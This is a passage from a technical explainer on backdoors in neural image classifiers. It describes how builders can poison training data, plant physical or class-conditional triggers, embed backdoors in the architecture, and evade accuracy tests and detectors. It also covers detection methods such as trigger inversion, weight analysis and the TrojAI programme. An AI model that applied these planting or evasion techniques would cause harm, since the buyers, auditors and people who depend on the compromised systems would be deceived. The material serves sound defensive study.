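| | Builder | Buyer |
|---|---|---|
| Training pictures and labels | Can add, alter or relabel any of them | May have supplied some, but can't see what the builder added |
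| Training procedure | Controls every setting | Doesn't see it |
| Finished weights | Keeps a copy | May receive them, or may only be able to submit pictures |
| Acceptance test | Doesn't have the test pictures | Chooses the pictures and the pass mark |
| Trigger | Knows it | Doesn't know whether there is one |
| Network in use | Decides how its side's tanks look | Sees every picture and every label |

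An honest supplier can also deliver a backdoored network if someone else has tampered with its data. Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026) describe one way to do this in *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence*, the final report of TrojAI, a programme on backdoors run by the US intelligence research agency IARPA. Large picture collections are sometimes spread over many web servers. When a server's domain name expires, anyone can buy it and put different pictures at the old addresses, and developers who still trust the collection will download them.

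Employees are another risk because they have access to the data and the training code. Reese and colleagues cite a press report that an intern at ByteDance, the company behind TikTok, allegedly sabotaged a model's training by altering code. The report doesn't mention a backdoor, but someone with that access could probably have planted one.

An enemy could also replace a good network while someone is downloading it. A user can check for this by comparing the file with a published hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file. Gu and colleagues found that 20 of the 27 entries in the Caffe Model Zoo, a popular source of free networks, gave no hash. One popular network had a hash that didn't match its file, and none of the 25 user comments mentioned this. Keras, another source, published hashes, but a bug in its software prevented the comparison.

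All the evidence that follows comes from experiments. Reese and colleagues report that hidden triggers are not currently seen in real use, and that tests on networks in public collections found no coordinated attacks. This is only weak evidence of safety, because a well-made backdoor is hard to notice.

### Choosing the marking first

Unlike an outsider who has only the network's weights, the builder can choose the marking first and then train the network to respond to it. Gu and colleagues point out that such a marking could be less noticeable than stickers computed to fool a network that hasn't been tampered with. They tested a yellow square, a picture of a bomb and a picture of a flower, and all three worked.

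The builder's marking can also be much smaller. In the earlier example of a distant tank, a patch of 7 by 7 pixels could shift the margin between "wood rabbit" and "tank" by only about 1.5, when the attacker needed 10. That estimate assumed gradient entries of 0.02, which an outsider has to accept. A builder can train the network to be far more sensitive to yellow squares. If the entries for those pixels averaged 0.2, the same patch would shift the margin by

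147 × 0.5 × 0.2 ≈ 15.

The drawback is that the builder must choose the trigger before delivery. Once the buyer notices a few tanks with yellow squares, it can add pictures of them to its own training data, leaving the trigger of little use. The builder can reduce this risk by planting several triggers. The IARPA programme put up to four in one network.

In *Marksman Backdoor*, Doan, Lao and Li (2022) went further and let the attacker choose the label at the moment of attack. They trained the classifier together with a second network, which takes a picture and any of the classifier's labels and produces a faint pattern that makes the classifier output that label. In several experiments the attack always succeeded, and the classifier kept its accuracy on ordinary pictures. When they instead planted a separate patch for every label, either accuracy or the success rate fell. But the method is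 of little use for painting a tank, because each pattern suits only one image file and the tank's owner needs only one or two false labels.

Instead of planting a trigger, a builder can keep a copy of the weights and use it to compute an adversarial patch whenever it needs one. If the buyer learns to recognise that patch, the builder can compute another. An auditor looking for a planted trigger would find nothing. However, adversarial patches are conspicuous and work poorly at a distance. If the buyer retrains the network, the builder's copy will no longer match it exactly, though it would still be an excellent surrogate for a transfer attack.

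### Poisoned training pictures

Gu and colleagues planted their backdoors by adding marked pictures with false labels to the training collection, which is called poisoning. The training program then minimises the sum of two parts, as Guo and colleagues write it:

(sum of loss(x, true label) over ordinary pictures) + (sum of loss(x', attacker's label) over marked pictures).

For a marked tank labeled "wood rabbit", the calculation starts as it does in an attack on the pixels, but the program then adjusts the weights instead of the pixels. The ordinary tank pictures push the weights the other way, so the network can get a low loss on both groups only by responding to the yellow square that distinguishes them.

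Gu and colleagues first tried this on handwritten digits, with a small network that classified 99.5 per cent correctly. The trigger was one bright pixel, or a small pattern of them, in a corner that was dark in every ordinary picture. With the single pixel, they tried all 90 ways of turning one digit into another, and each time the network gave the attacker's label to at least 99.91 per cent of marked digits. The error rate on unmarked digits was between 0.45 and 0.67 per cent, compared with 0.5 per cent for the unpoisoned network. In another version, the trigger made the network read each digit as the next one up, so that a marked 3 was labelled a 4. This worked on more than 99 per cent of marked digits. The attack worked when 10 per cent of the training images were poisoned.

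Their second experiment used 8,612 photographs of American traffic signs in three classes: stop, speed limit and warning. They pasted a trigger about the size of a Post-it note near the bottom of the signs, scaled to each sign's size in the picture, and labelled the marked stop signs as speed limit signs.

| Network | Average accuracy on unmarked signs | Accuracy on unmarked speed limit signs | Marked stop signs labelled "speed limit" |
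|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 90.0% | 88.3% | not applicable |
| Yellow square | 89.3% | 82.9% | 90.3% |
| Bomb | 87.1% | 76.3% | 94.2% |
| Flower | 90.2% | 84.7% | 93.7% |

The bomb backdoor lowered accuracy on unmarked signs by 2.9 percentage points. Gu and colleagues put the loss at less than 1 per cent, which is true only of the yellow square and the flower. All three backdoors also lowered accuracy on speed limit signs, by 3.6 to 12 points. A buyer who had a network without a backdoor for comparison might have noticed this by checking each class separately. A builder could presumably reduce the side effect by training several networks and delivering the best.

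They also stuck a real yellow Post-it note on a stop sign near their office and photographed it. The network labelled it a speed limit sign with 95 per cent confidence. One sign is too few to give a success rate, but the test shows that a trigger added digitally to training pictures can work as a real object.

A data supplier may be unable to choose the labels, because the buyer's own staff assign them. Guo and colleagues call an attack under this restriction "clean-label". The IARPA programme used one against programs that detect malicious software. It put the trigger into harmless files and left them labelled "harmless", so the network learned to treat the trigger as a sign that a file was safe. The equivalent for the tank would be adding yellow squares to pictures of rabbits. This method is probably weaker, because a network that can already recognise a rabbit by its ears is less likely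 to learn to rely on the square.

### Whether the backdoor survives retraining

Buyers often adapt a purchased network to their own pictures. Gu and colleagues tested whether this would remove a backdoor by retraining their American network on Swedish signs, using only clean pictures. They followed a common shortcut, which keeps the convolutional layers as they are and retrains only the last few layers. The shortcut therefore didn't change three groups of units in the last convolutional layer that they had already found to be active only when the trigger was present.

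The new network got 74.9 per cent of unmarked Swedish signs right, slightly more than the 72.7 per cent for a network adapted from one without a backdoor. With the trigger on the signs, the new network's accuracy fell to 61.6 per cent and the other's to 70.2 per cent. A builder who expects retraining can strengthen the backdoor beforehand. When Gu and colleagues multiplied the weights leading into the trigger units by 20 before handing over the American network, the Swedish network's accuracy fell to 45.1 per cent on marked signs and 68.3 per cent on unmarked ones.

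These figures count any wrong label. The user replaced the layers that connected the trigger to a particular label, so a builder in this position could probably still cause mistakes but not choose "rabbit" as the label.

### Altering a finished network

Someone who handles a network after training, such as a reseller or an employee, may not have the training pictures. Liu and colleagues published a method for this situation in 2018. As Reese and colleagues describe it, the attacker uses the network itself to compute artificial training pictures and a trigger that strongly activates chosen units inside the network. Training the network briefly on the artificial pictures then plants the backdoor. Sgambati, in *Trojaning Attack on Neural Network*, a university lecture about the method, says that it takes minutes to hours and succeeded nearly every time in five applications. The attacker cannot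 choose the trigger freely, because the method computes it to suit the network.

An attacker can also change the weights directly, without further training. *Handcrafted Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (2021) reports success rates of at least 96 per cent, while accuracy on ordinary pictures fell by less than 3 per cent. The method needed 50 to 250 sample pictures, and took minutes on simple networks and about an hour on a complex one.

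### A backdoor in the architecture

A buyer who distrusts the weights can train the same design from scratch. This removes any backdoor stored in the weights, but *Architectural Backdoors in Neural Networks* (Bober-Irizar, Shumailov and colleagues, 2022) showed that a builder can put one in the design itself.

They added a connection that carries the original picture past most of the network to a late layer. On the way, a fixed formula looks for the trigger. In their first version, with pixel values scaled from −1 for black to 1 for white, the formula replaces each value v with

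(e^v − 1)^10,

where e is again about 2.718. A white pixel gives about 224 and a light grey one, at 0.5, gives 0.013, so only white pixels matter. The next step replaces each result with the lowest one in the 3-by-3 block around it, which leaves a large number only where the whole block is white. The late layer adds this number to its normal values, and a large one swamps them. Without the trigger, the formula adds almost nothing and the network works normally.

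Plain white areas are common in photographs, so a second version responds only where white and black pixels occur in the same small block, as in a tiny checkerboard. False alarms on ordinary pictures are a problem for the builder because, if they happen often, training can adjust the other weights to cancel the formula's effect. Training can't change the formula itself, which contains no trainable weights.

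Bober-Irizar and colleagues compared the checkerboard version with two backdoors stored in weights. The accuracy figures in the table are for CIFAR-10, where guessing would give 10 per cent. For each attack, they trained 50 networks and kept the one in which the trigger did the most damage, considering only networks that classified at least 75 per cent of unmarked pictures correctly. To test further training, they took networks trained on German road signs and trained them further on Belgian ones. To test retraining from scratch, they used several collections, including photographs of celebrities.

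| Backdoor | Accuracy, unmarked pictures | Accuracy, marked pictures | After further training on new pictures | After retraining from scratch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.4% | 77.8% | not applicable | not applicable |
| Poisoned pictures | 81.2% | 10.1% | Fades slowly | Gone |
| Weights changed directly | 77.0% | 19.6% | Gone after one pass through the pictures | Gone |
| Architecture | 80.2% | 10.0% | Remains | Remains |

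The backdoor from poisoned pictures faded here, although Gu and colleagues found that theirs survived. Theirs probably survived because they retrained only the last layers. A buyer who retrains every layer therefore has a better chance of weakening this kind of backdoor, though this takes more computing.

The architectural backdoor is seriously limited for the tank's owner because the builder can't choose the label. The formula disturbs a late layer, but the weights after that layer come from the buyer's training, so the builder can't know them in advance. In one retrained face classifier, the trigger made the network label every celebrity as Will Smith, though the builder hadn't chosen that label. Bober-Irizar and colleagues think a targeted version would be possible if the design treated the output labels differently.

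A buyer can also find this backdoor by reading the design. A direct connection from the picture to a late layer is unusual, and Bober-Irizar and colleagues suggest rejecting any network that has one. Reese and colleagues left architectural backdoors out of their detection tests for a similar reason. Most buyers expect a well-known design such as ResNet-50, and a supplier would have to justify any departure from it. Inspection is harder when a program has designed the network, because such designs are often irregular even without a backdoor. *Architectural Backdoors in Deep Learning* (2025), a survey, warns that these increasingly complex designs can hide the extra logic. But when Bober-Irizar and colleagues altered one such design program to look for backdoored architectures, the trigger had too little effect to matter, and further training removed it within a few passes through the data.

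### Triggers that act on one class

If a yellow square made the network label everything as a rabbit, the buyer might discover the backdoor by accident, for example when a van with a yellow sign came out as a rabbit. The builder can avoid this by making the trigger work only on tanks. Reese and colleagues call such a trigger "class-conditional". To plant one, they also put the trigger on training pictures of other classes and left those labels correct. In the tank example, vans and trucks with a yellow square keep their labels and only tanks with one are labelled as rabbits, so the network has to learn the combination of tank and square.

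The IARPA programme also made triggers that worked only in a certain position, such as the lower left of an object, or only in a certain colour. Others were colour filters over the whole picture, like the sepia effect in a photo app. Each condition makes it less likely that someone will discover the trigger by accident, but also makes the marking harder to use in the field. It could fail if a crew paints the square in the wrong place or the camera is on the wrong side of the tank.

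### Everyday objects as triggers

In *Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Learning Systems in the Physical World*, Wenger, Passanati and colleagues (2020) tested whether ordinary objects could trigger backdoors in face recognition systems. They photographed ten volunteers with and without seven objects, taking 3,205 pictures in all. The objects were coloured dot stickers, sunglasses, two temporary tattoos, white tape, a bandana and clip-on earrings. They poisoned a quarter of the training pictures and tested the attack on three networks, using each volunteer in turn as the target.

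On VGG16 and ResNet50, every object except the earrings produced the chosen name at least 95 per cent of the time. On DenseNet the rates for those six objects ranged from 81 per cent for white tape to 98 per cent for the bandana. ResNet50's accuracy on ordinary photographs fell from 99 to about 90 per cent when the backdoor used the dots or either tattoo, but was 100 per cent with the sunglasses or the bandana.

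The earrings succeeded only 69 per cent of the time on VGG16 and 58 per cent on ResNet50, which Wenger and colleagues traced to the earrings' position. When they edited the photographs to put the earrings on the face, the success rate on VGG16 rose to 99 per cent. Moving the sunglasses off the face lowered the sunglasses' success rate from 99 to 81 per cent. The networks had learned to rely on faces and made little use of the edges of the photographs. For a tank, this suggests putting the marking on a part the network relies on, perhaps the turret. However, Wenger and colleagues retrained only the last two layers of networks that already recognised faces, and a builder who trains every layer may have more freedom in where to put the marking.

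They also tested whether an attacker who controls only part of the data could succeed. They added their ten volunteers to a collection of 65 public figures and poisoned a quarter of the volunteers' pictures, with one of the public figures as the target. The sunglasses, the bandana and both tattoos still worked at least 97 per cent of the time, while the dots fell to 85 per cent and the white tape to 68 per cent. An attacker doesn't have to photograph the real object, because networks trained on pictures with digitally added sunglasses or bandanas also responded to people wearing real ones.

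The evidence for objects other than faces is more limited. In a small test with nine object classes and a yellow smiley sticker as the trigger, both accuracy and the attack's success rate were above 90 per cent once a tenth of the training pictures were poisoned. *Natural Backdoor Datasets* (Wenger and Bhattacharjee, 2022) later found that collections such as ImageNet already contain usable triggers, because some everyday objects appear in pictures of several other classes. A builder could use one of these triggers by relabelling existing photographs, without adding anything to them.

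IARPA's *TrojAI*, a leaflet about the programme, gives a military example. A classifier separates soldiers from civilians by their combat clothing, and the attacker trains it to label anyone wearing a certain military patch as a civilian. The leaflet says a trigger should be rare in normal use, so that it doesn't lower accuracy or raise suspicion, or should at least appear only when the attacker wants it to. A patch the enemy's soldiers already wear would be a poor choice, because the buyer would probably test the classifier on photographs of those soldiers and see that it labelled them as civilians. The enemy would do better to design a new patch and issue it after the buyer had accepted the classifier.

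### Why accuracy tests miss it

Developers usually test ImageNet classifiers on a set of 50,000 pictures, 50 for each label. Suppose that a network labelled all 50 tanks as rabbits, even without a trigger. Its overall accuracy would fall by at most

50 / 50,000 = 0.1 percentage points.

For the version of ResNet-50 described earlier, that would lower accuracy from 80.858 to no less than 80.758 per cent. A result based on 50,000 pictures has a standard error of about 0.18 percentage points at this level of accuracy, so chance alone could easily produce a larger difference. The buyer would see the problem immediately if they checked the accuracy for "tank" separately, because it would be zero.

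A planted trigger is harder to catch, because it has no effect on unmarked tanks. If none of the 50 tanks has a yellow square on it, the trigger lowers neither the overall accuracy nor the accuracy on tanks. If one of them had a square, overall accuracy would fall by 0.002 percentage points, adding one mistake to the roughly 9,570 that the network makes anyway.

A larger test set helps only if it contains the trigger. If the trigger appears by chance on a share q of tank pictures, the probability of including it at least once among n pictures is

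1 − (1 − q)^n.

If q is one in 10,000 and n is 1,000, this is about 9.5 per cent. Even then, the buyer would have to recognise that a single tank labelled "wood rabbit" was not an ordinary error.

A backdoored network may score higher on accuracy tests than one without a backdoor. This happened in Gu and colleagues' experiments with the flower trigger and with the Swedish signs, so a buyer choosing on accuracy alone would have chosen the backdoored network. The differences were small and may have been due to chance, but a builder can train many networks and deliver one that happens to do well on ordinary pictures and responds reliably to the trigger.

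The buyer could add markings of its own to the test pictures, but there are too many possible markings to test them all. A square of only 4 by 4 blocks, each in one of eight colours, has 8^16 possible patterns, or about 280 trillion. At 1,000 pictures a second, testing each pattern once, on one picture and in one position, would take almost 9,000 years.

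## Searching a finished classifier for a planted trigger

An auditor can't find a planted trigger by guessing, since even a 10-by-10 grid of black and white cells has 2^100 possible patterns. But an auditor who has the weights can calculate a gradient and use it to improve a wrong guess. The guess doesn't have to become perfect, because, as Reese and colleagues point out, a pattern that only resembles the trigger can still activate the backdoor.

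### Working backwards from the label

Trigger inversion uses the gradient to calculate a small pattern that acts like a trigger. *Neural Cleanse*, by Wang, Yao and colleagues, introduced the version that most later methods build on or use as a baseline. The auditor needs the weights, some computing power and a set of correctly labelled ordinary pictures, but no pictures containing the trigger.

The method relies on a difference in size between the patterns that fool clean networks and those that fool networks with a backdoor. In a clean network, a pattern that makes every picture get the label "wood rabbit" usually has to be large, because it must overcome the evidence for whatever the picture shows, whether a dog, a teapot or a tank. In a network with a backdoor for "wood rabbit", the trigger already produces that label on every picture, so the smallest pattern that works can be no larger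 than the trigger. The builder probably kept the trigger small to avoid attention.

The program looks for a mask m and a pattern p, as in the design of an adversarial patch. A patch designer fixes the mask beforehand, but here the program adjusts it too. Each entry of the mask can take any value from 0 to 1, so a value of 0.3 shows 30 per cent of the pattern and 70 per cent of the original picture. For each label t, the program minimises

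(average over ordinary pictures x of loss((1 − m)x + m p, t)) + λ × (sum of the entries of m).

The first part is low when the marked pictures receive the label t. The second part penalises a large mask, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. In outline, the search runs as follows:

```
for each label t on the list:
    start with some mask m and pattern p
    repeat many times:
        put p through m onto a batch of ordinary pictures
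        change m and p by gradient descent to lower the sum above
        adjust λ so that over 99% of the pictures still get label t
    record the sum of the entries of m as the mask size for t
flag every label whose mask is abnormally small
```

### Deciding which masks are too small

Every label yields some mask, even in an honest network, so the auditor needs a rule for "abnormally small". Wang and colleagues compare each mask with the median. Suppose that a classifier has seven labels, and that their masks have sizes of 12, 60, 70, 75, 80, 85 and 90. The median is 75. The distances from it are 63, 15, 5, 0, 5, 10 and 15, and the median of those distances is 10. Multiplying this by 1.4826 gives 14.8, which estimates the standard deviation if the sizes follow a normal distribution. The anomaly index of a label is its distance from the median divided by this number:

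- for the mask of size 12, 63 / 14.8 ≈ 4.2;
- for the mask of size 60, 15 / 14.8 ≈ 1.0.

The program flags a label if its index is above 2 and its mask is smaller than the median. Here it flags only the first label. The mean and standard deviation would work less well because one extreme mask would shift both.

Wang and colleagues tried the method on six backdoored networks. They made four by poisoning 10 to 20 per cent of the training pictures with a white square covering about 1 per cent of each picture. The other two were face classifiers that Liu and colleagues had altered after training. All six had an index above 3, while the matching clean networks were all below 2. The method also identified the correct target label in all six.

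The search also flagged some harmless labels. In a face classifier with 1,283 names, it flagged 23 harmless ones along with the real target. If mask sizes followed a normal distribution, about 2.3 per cent of harmless labels, or 29 out of 1,282, would fall far enough below the median to be flagged by chance. A rule that works well for ten labels can therefore produce a long list of suspects for a thousand. The clean version of the same classifier raised no alarm, so chance may not be the whole explanation.

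The search recovers a pattern as well as a label. The table compares the size of each planted trigger with the size of the mask the program found.

| Network | Planted trigger (pixels) | Recovered mask |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 16 | 12.0 |
| German road signs | 16 | 14.7 |
| Faces, 1,283 names | 25 | 22.8 |
| Faces, 65 names | 576 | 171.1 |
| Faces, altered after training, square trigger | 3,481 | 311.2 |
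| Faces, altered after training, watermark trigger | 3,598 | 574.2 |

In the first four networks, the recovered pattern appeared in the same place as the planted square and looked roughly like it. Some pixels were missing, partly because the penalty removes any that the backdoor doesn't need. In the last two, the pattern was less than a sixth of the trigger's size, appeared elsewhere in the picture and looked different, but it still produced the attacker's label. An auditor might therefore learn that someone has tampered with the label "wood rabbit" without learning which marking to look for on enemy tanks.

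The method depends on the trigger being small and the target label being unusual. In Wang and colleagues' tests on road signs, the index fell below the threshold when the white square was larger than 14 by 14 pixels, or about a fifth of the picture. With 1,283 names, where harmless labels need larger masks, they could detect triggers that covered 39 per cent of the picture. Detection also became very difficult when more than 8 of the 43 road-sign labels had backdoors, because small masks were no longer rare. Even then, every label with a backdoor had a smaller mask than every label without one, so a person looking at the recovered patterns could have noticed the backdoors.

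A builder can also plant several triggers for one label. In one case, nine white squares in different positions all triggered the same road-sign label, and a search found only one of them. An auditor who stops after finding one trigger could therefore miss eight others that still work.

### The cost with 1,000 labels

Wang and colleagues took an average of 14.6 seconds to search each label, or 5.2 hours on a single graphics processor for a classifier with 1,283 labels and pictures of 55 by 47 pixels. They cut the total to 1.3 hours by stopping every search early, then finishing only the searches for the 100 most suspicious labels and another 100 picked at random for comparison. For larger networks, with 2,622 labels and pictures of 224 by 224 pixels, they estimated that a full search would take up to 17 days.

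These times assume a trigger that works on any object. If the yellow square changes only tanks into rabbits, a search for one pattern that changes every kind of object will miss it, because the square has no effect on a dog or a teapot. The auditor has to search each pair of a true label and a false one separately. With 1,000 labels there are

1,000 × 999 = 999,000

such pairs. At a minute each, they would take about 694 days on one processor. A minute may even be optimistic. The 17-day estimate works out at about nine minutes per label, and at that rate the pairs would take almost 18 years. Wang and colleagues tried the pairwise search successfully on handwritten digits, which have only 90 pairs. They also suggested that a divide-and-conquer method could make it much cheaper, but left that for later work.

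An auditor can split the work among many processors, since no pair depends on another. Knowing which objects matter helps even more. An army that mainly wants to know whether its classifier will overlook tanks can search only the 999 pairs that start from "tank", which takes less than 17 hours at a minute each. This search would miss a trigger planted for another vehicle, such as "half track".

Another way to save time is to give up early on unpromising labels. K-Arm, which Reese and colleagues describe, works on one label at a time and repeatedly chooses which to continue with. It usually picks labels whose masks are already small or are shrinking quickly, but leaves some of the choice to chance so that it can return to neglected labels. The rate of shrinkage matters because the target label's mask can be large at first. In one backdoored network, it was still larger than the masks of many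 harmless labels after four rounds of optimisation, and only later stood out. K-Arm reduced search time by 62 to 99 per cent compared with two earlier methods. If the same savings applied to the 694 days, the search would take between 7 and 264 days.

### Looking only at the weights

In weight analysis, the auditor looks for traces that planting a backdoor would leave in the network's weights, without searching for the trigger or showing the network any pictures. Usually the auditor trains a second program, the detector, on many networks already known to be clean or backdoored. For each one, the detector receives measurements such as the largest, smallest and average weight in every layer. It learns which measurements tend to differ between the two groups, then estimates the probability that a new network has a backdoor.

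One simple check needs no such training. In the last layer of a typical classifier, each label has its own row of weights, and its logit is a weighted sum of features that are never negative. If a trigger has to make "wood rabbit" win whatever else is in the picture, training tends to give that row unusually large positive weights. A team at the University of California, San Diego, added up each row and tested whether one total stood apart from the rest. Suppose that five labels have totals of 2, 3, 4, 5 and 14. The test divides the gap between the highest total and its neighbour by the whole range:

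(14 − 5) / (14 − 2) = 0.75.

A result near 1 means one label is far from all the others. The reasoning applies to triggers that work on every kind of object, so a trigger that works only on tanks would probably produce a weaker signal.

Comparing individual weights between networks is harder, because the order of the units inside a network is arbitrary. If two networks start training from different random weights, one may use unit 12 for the same job that the other gives to unit 340. One remedy is to sort the weights in each layer by size before comparing them. Reese and colleagues report that in tests this helped greatly with networks trained from scratch. Sorting raised the AUC from 0.54 to 0.87 for one kind of handwritten-digit classifier, and from 0.44 to 0.90 for one kind of road-sign classifier. AUC is the probability that a detector gives a random backdoored network a higher score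 than a random clean one, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.

Sorting worsened detection when all the networks came from the same pre-trained original. Their units were still in the same order, so sorting discarded useful information, and the AUC for one set of ResNet classifiers fell from 1.0 to 0.80. With such networks, the auditor can do better by subtracting the original's weights and examining what the supplier changed. An army should therefore ask which public network the supplier started from and download its own copy for comparison. The supplier could lie, however, or train from scratch, in which case there would be no original to subtract.

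Once a weight-analysis detector exists, it works very quickly. In a test on malware classifiers, one checked all the networks in about ten minutes. But it returns only a probability. Trigger inversion gives the auditor a pattern to put on ordinary pictures to see whether the label changes, which is much better evidence to present to a supplier. Reese and colleagues suggest using weight analysis as a quick first check, then trigger inversion on the networks that look suspicious.

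With the dataset and type of trigger held fixed, weight analysis was less accurate at detecting backdoors in larger networks. Small changes to many weights can add up to a strong backdoor, just as small changes to many pixels can add up to a large shift in a logit. In a small network, the builder must change each weight more, which leaves clearer traces. A large network doing a simple job also has spare capacity for a backdoor that doesn't disturb anything else. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of size, because the networks also differed in design, and a larger network gives the detector more measurements, so the detector needs more examples to learn from.

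### The TrojAI programme

Researchers who test a detector on backdoors they planted themselves can tune it, even unintentionally, to the answers they already know. IARPA's TrojAI programme, which began in 2020 to develop ways to detect backdoors, avoided this problem by testing detectors on secret networks. In each round of the programme, a testing team led by NIST trained a new collection of networks, about half with backdoors. It published some of them with the answers, so that research teams could develop their detectors, and kept the rest for the tests.

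Teams submitted finished programs instead of lists of guesses. The testers ran each program on the hidden networks, on machines without an internet connection, and published its score. A team could submit roughly every 12 hours, which would let it improve its score by trial and error, so the testers also kept another group of networks in reserve. They made 19,264 networks over the whole programme, for many kinds of task, including image classification, language and malware detection.

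Each image in the early rounds showed an invented traffic sign pasted onto a street scene. The trigger was usually a coloured polygon on the sign or in the background, or a colour filter over the whole picture. Later rounds had fewer published example networks, in some cases only one clean and one backdoored, because a real buyer is unlikely to have hundreds of examples.

A table in the final report by Reese and colleagues lists the AUC scores of three teams that used trigger inversion on image classifiers.

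| Round | Purdue | SRI | Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2020 | 0.91 | not listed | not listed |
| August 2020 | 0.91 | 0.88 | 0.71 |
| December 2020 | 0.92 | 0.91 | 0.65 |
| February 2021 | 0.90 | 0.93 | 0.61 |
| September 2022 | not listed | 0.86 | not listed |

The programme originally ranked teams by cross-entropy, a loss also used to train classifiers. Lower scores are better, and a detector that gives every network a 50 per cent probability of having a backdoor scores 0.69. Confident mistakes raise the score sharply. Indiana's detector for August 2020 ranked networks better than chance, with an AUC of 0.71, but its cross-entropy was 6.19. Teams learned to avoid extreme probabilities, which improved their scores without finding any more backdoors, and the programme later made AUC its main measure.

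An AUC of about 0.9 is good, but an auditor has to decide whether each network has a backdoor, and how far to trust an alarm depends on how common backdoors are. Suppose a detector catches 90 per cent of backdoored networks and wrongly flags 10 per cent of clean ones. If half of all networks have backdoors, as in the programme, nine out of ten alarms are correct. If only 10 networks in 1,000 have one, the detector finds 9 of them but also flags 99 of the 990 clean ones, so only about one alarm in twelve is correct. Many false alarms in the programme came from clean networks with natural vulnerabilities, which can look much like backdoors.

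On the September 2022 image round, weight analysis did better than trigger inversion. A detector that compared weights after subtracting a reference network reached an AUC of 0.99. But the testers had published 288 example networks for that round, and the suspect networks came from known pre-trained originals. A buyer with one unfamiliar classifier has neither advantage. Reese and colleagues judge that trigger inversion was arguably more successful over the whole programme, especially as networks became larger.

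Backdoors that a builder has specifically designed to evade detectors lower these scores, for weight analysis and trigger inversion alike.

### What made backdoors hard to find

NIST's testers also examined which networks the better detectors got wrong. For the September 2022 round, they studied 96 detectors from six teams, with an average AUC of 0.924. When a backdoored network had no filter trigger, detection accuracy dropped by more than 20 per cent. An auditor worried about painted tanks would face the harder kind of trigger to find, because a yellow square is local, like the polygons. The result is a little surprising, since a filter changes the whole picture and so breaks the assumption of a small mask. However, some of the detectors didn't search for a mask at all, and others used methods designed to cope with filters.

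Detectors correctly judged 87 per cent of networks with more than 15 labels but only 76 per cent of those with fewer. A label with a backdoor may stand out more when there are many others to compare it with. If so, a classifier with 1,000 labels may give clearer results than the programme's road-sign networks, though searching it takes much longer.

Other findings changed from round to round. Backdoors were harder to find in less accurate networks in the February 2021 round, but in more accurate ones in the September 2022 round. The settings in the February 2021 round also allowed about 900 million combinations, and the testers could examine only around 300 of them. An auditor therefore shouldn't rely much on a rule drawn from one round.

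The detectors' performance also depended heavily on the round. The testers ran detectors written for each of three successive image rounds, from August 2020 to February 2021, on the networks from the other two. One team's December 2020 detector did well on that round but poorly on the others. SRI's February 2021 detector did well only on its own round. Purdue's detectors transferred better over time, and its last ones worked well on the August networks and tolerably on the December ones. All three rounds used image classifiers and similar triggers, so a real supplier's network could easily differ more from a detector's training examples than these rounds differed from one another.

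Detectors also tended to score better on the published networks than on the hidden ones, so they had partly memorised their examples. The detectors did about as well on the reserve networks as on the regular hidden ones, which suggests the teams gained little from submitting repeatedly. Combining detectors from several teams worked better than combining those from one team, probably because different methods make different mistakes, but the improvement didn't always carry over to the reserve networks.

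Towards the end of the programme, some teams tried to examine a network with few or no other networks as examples. One of the most successful methods trained new "student" networks to imitate the suspect network, then tested statistically for differences between the students and the suspect. Students of a backdoored network differed from it in ways that revealed the backdoor. Presumably they had learned its ordinary behaviour but not its response to the trigger, which made them cleaner copies for comparison.

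### Searching an object detector

Trigger inversion takes much more computation for the object detectors that drones and cameras use, because they score thousands of candidate boxes in each picture. The program has to search over which box the trigger affects as well as which label it produces. A trigger may also do something other than cause a false label. In the TrojAI rounds, some triggers made the detector move a box, and others made it miss an object.

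For the object-detection round of August 2022, the testers allowed ten minutes per network. Older methods that teams had adapted from image classifiers, including Neural Cleanse, needed an average of 50 hours, or 300 times as long. The Purdue team therefore developed ODSCAN, which narrows the search in three ways:

- It first makes a quick check for the pairs of true and false labels that look most suspicious.
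- For each of those pairs, it begins by pushing all the boxes towards the false label. After a few steps it continues only with the boxes that have responded most.
- It allows only polygons as triggers, but lets the optimisation change their shape.

Restricting the search to polygons matters because a builder can train a network to ignore patches that merely resemble the trigger, so the search program has to recover the shape quite closely to activate the backdoor. The restriction would be a disadvantage if the trigger were very different from a polygon, but most triggers for object detectors are patches, since a filter over a whole scene is hard to produce in the real world.

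ODSCAN checked a network in a few hundred seconds. Reese and colleagues report that its accuracy averaged 0.94 on 594 networks, 290 of which had backdoors. Six adapted older methods averaged 0.61, only slightly better than the 0.51 from calling every network clean.

The two object-detection rounds also show how much weight analysis depends on having similar examples. In August 2022, when all the networks used the same dataset and each used one of two designs, a detector that compared weights reached an AUC of 0.96, and ODSCAN reached 0.951. In February 2023, when the datasets and designs were more varied, the weight detector fell to 0.52, hardly better than guessing, while ODSCAN still scored 0.926.

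Vision-language models are harder to search because a builder can split the trigger between the picture and the question. The backdoor then works only if a certain marking appears in the picture and certain words appear in the question, so a search for either half alone is likely to fail. A method called TIJO searches for both halves together, looking for the visual half in the features the model extracts from the picture instead of in the pixels. It raised the AUC for detecting such backdoors from 0.6 to 0.92.

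### Showing an auditor what the network responds to

An auditor who wants to know what the trigger is may need more than a detector's result. Interpretability tools are meant to show people what a network responds to, and some researchers have tested them with planted backdoors. In *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, Casper, Li and colleagues (2023) planted 12 backdoors in a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, with triggers chosen so that most people would recognise them.

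| Kind of trigger | Triggers | How often the trigger worked |
|---|---|---|
| Patch on the picture | Smiley, clownfish, green star, strawberry | 92% to 98% |
| Style of the whole picture | Jaguar, elephant skin, jellybeans, wood grain | 82% to 100% |
| Object already in the picture | Fork, apple, sandwich, doughnut | 31% to 43% |

To poison the training data with each patch, they marked only one picture in 3,000, or about 400 from the whole collection. The network's accuracy on ordinary pictures fell by 2.9 percentage points. For the objects, they changed only the labels, for example by relabelling some photographs that contained a fork as "cicada".

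Casper and colleagues first tested 16 attribution tools, which take a picture and a label and map the parts of the picture that contributed most to the label. If a smiley makes the network label a dog "bullfrog", a good map should highlight the smiley. They gave the tools pictures that already contained a patch trigger and measured how well each map matched the area of the patch. For comparison, they used an edge detector, a program that marks sharp changes in brightness without using any information about the network. Most of the tools did little better than the edge detector, if at all.

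This is a poor result given how easy the conditions were. A real auditor has no picture with the trigger in it, and an attribution map can't highlight a trigger that isn't in the picture. An auditor who did have such a picture would see that the network had labelled a dog as a bullfrog, and could find the trigger by covering parts of the picture until the label changed back.

Feature synthesis tools don't need a picture with the trigger because they create new images that produce a given label. Casper and colleagues compared seven:

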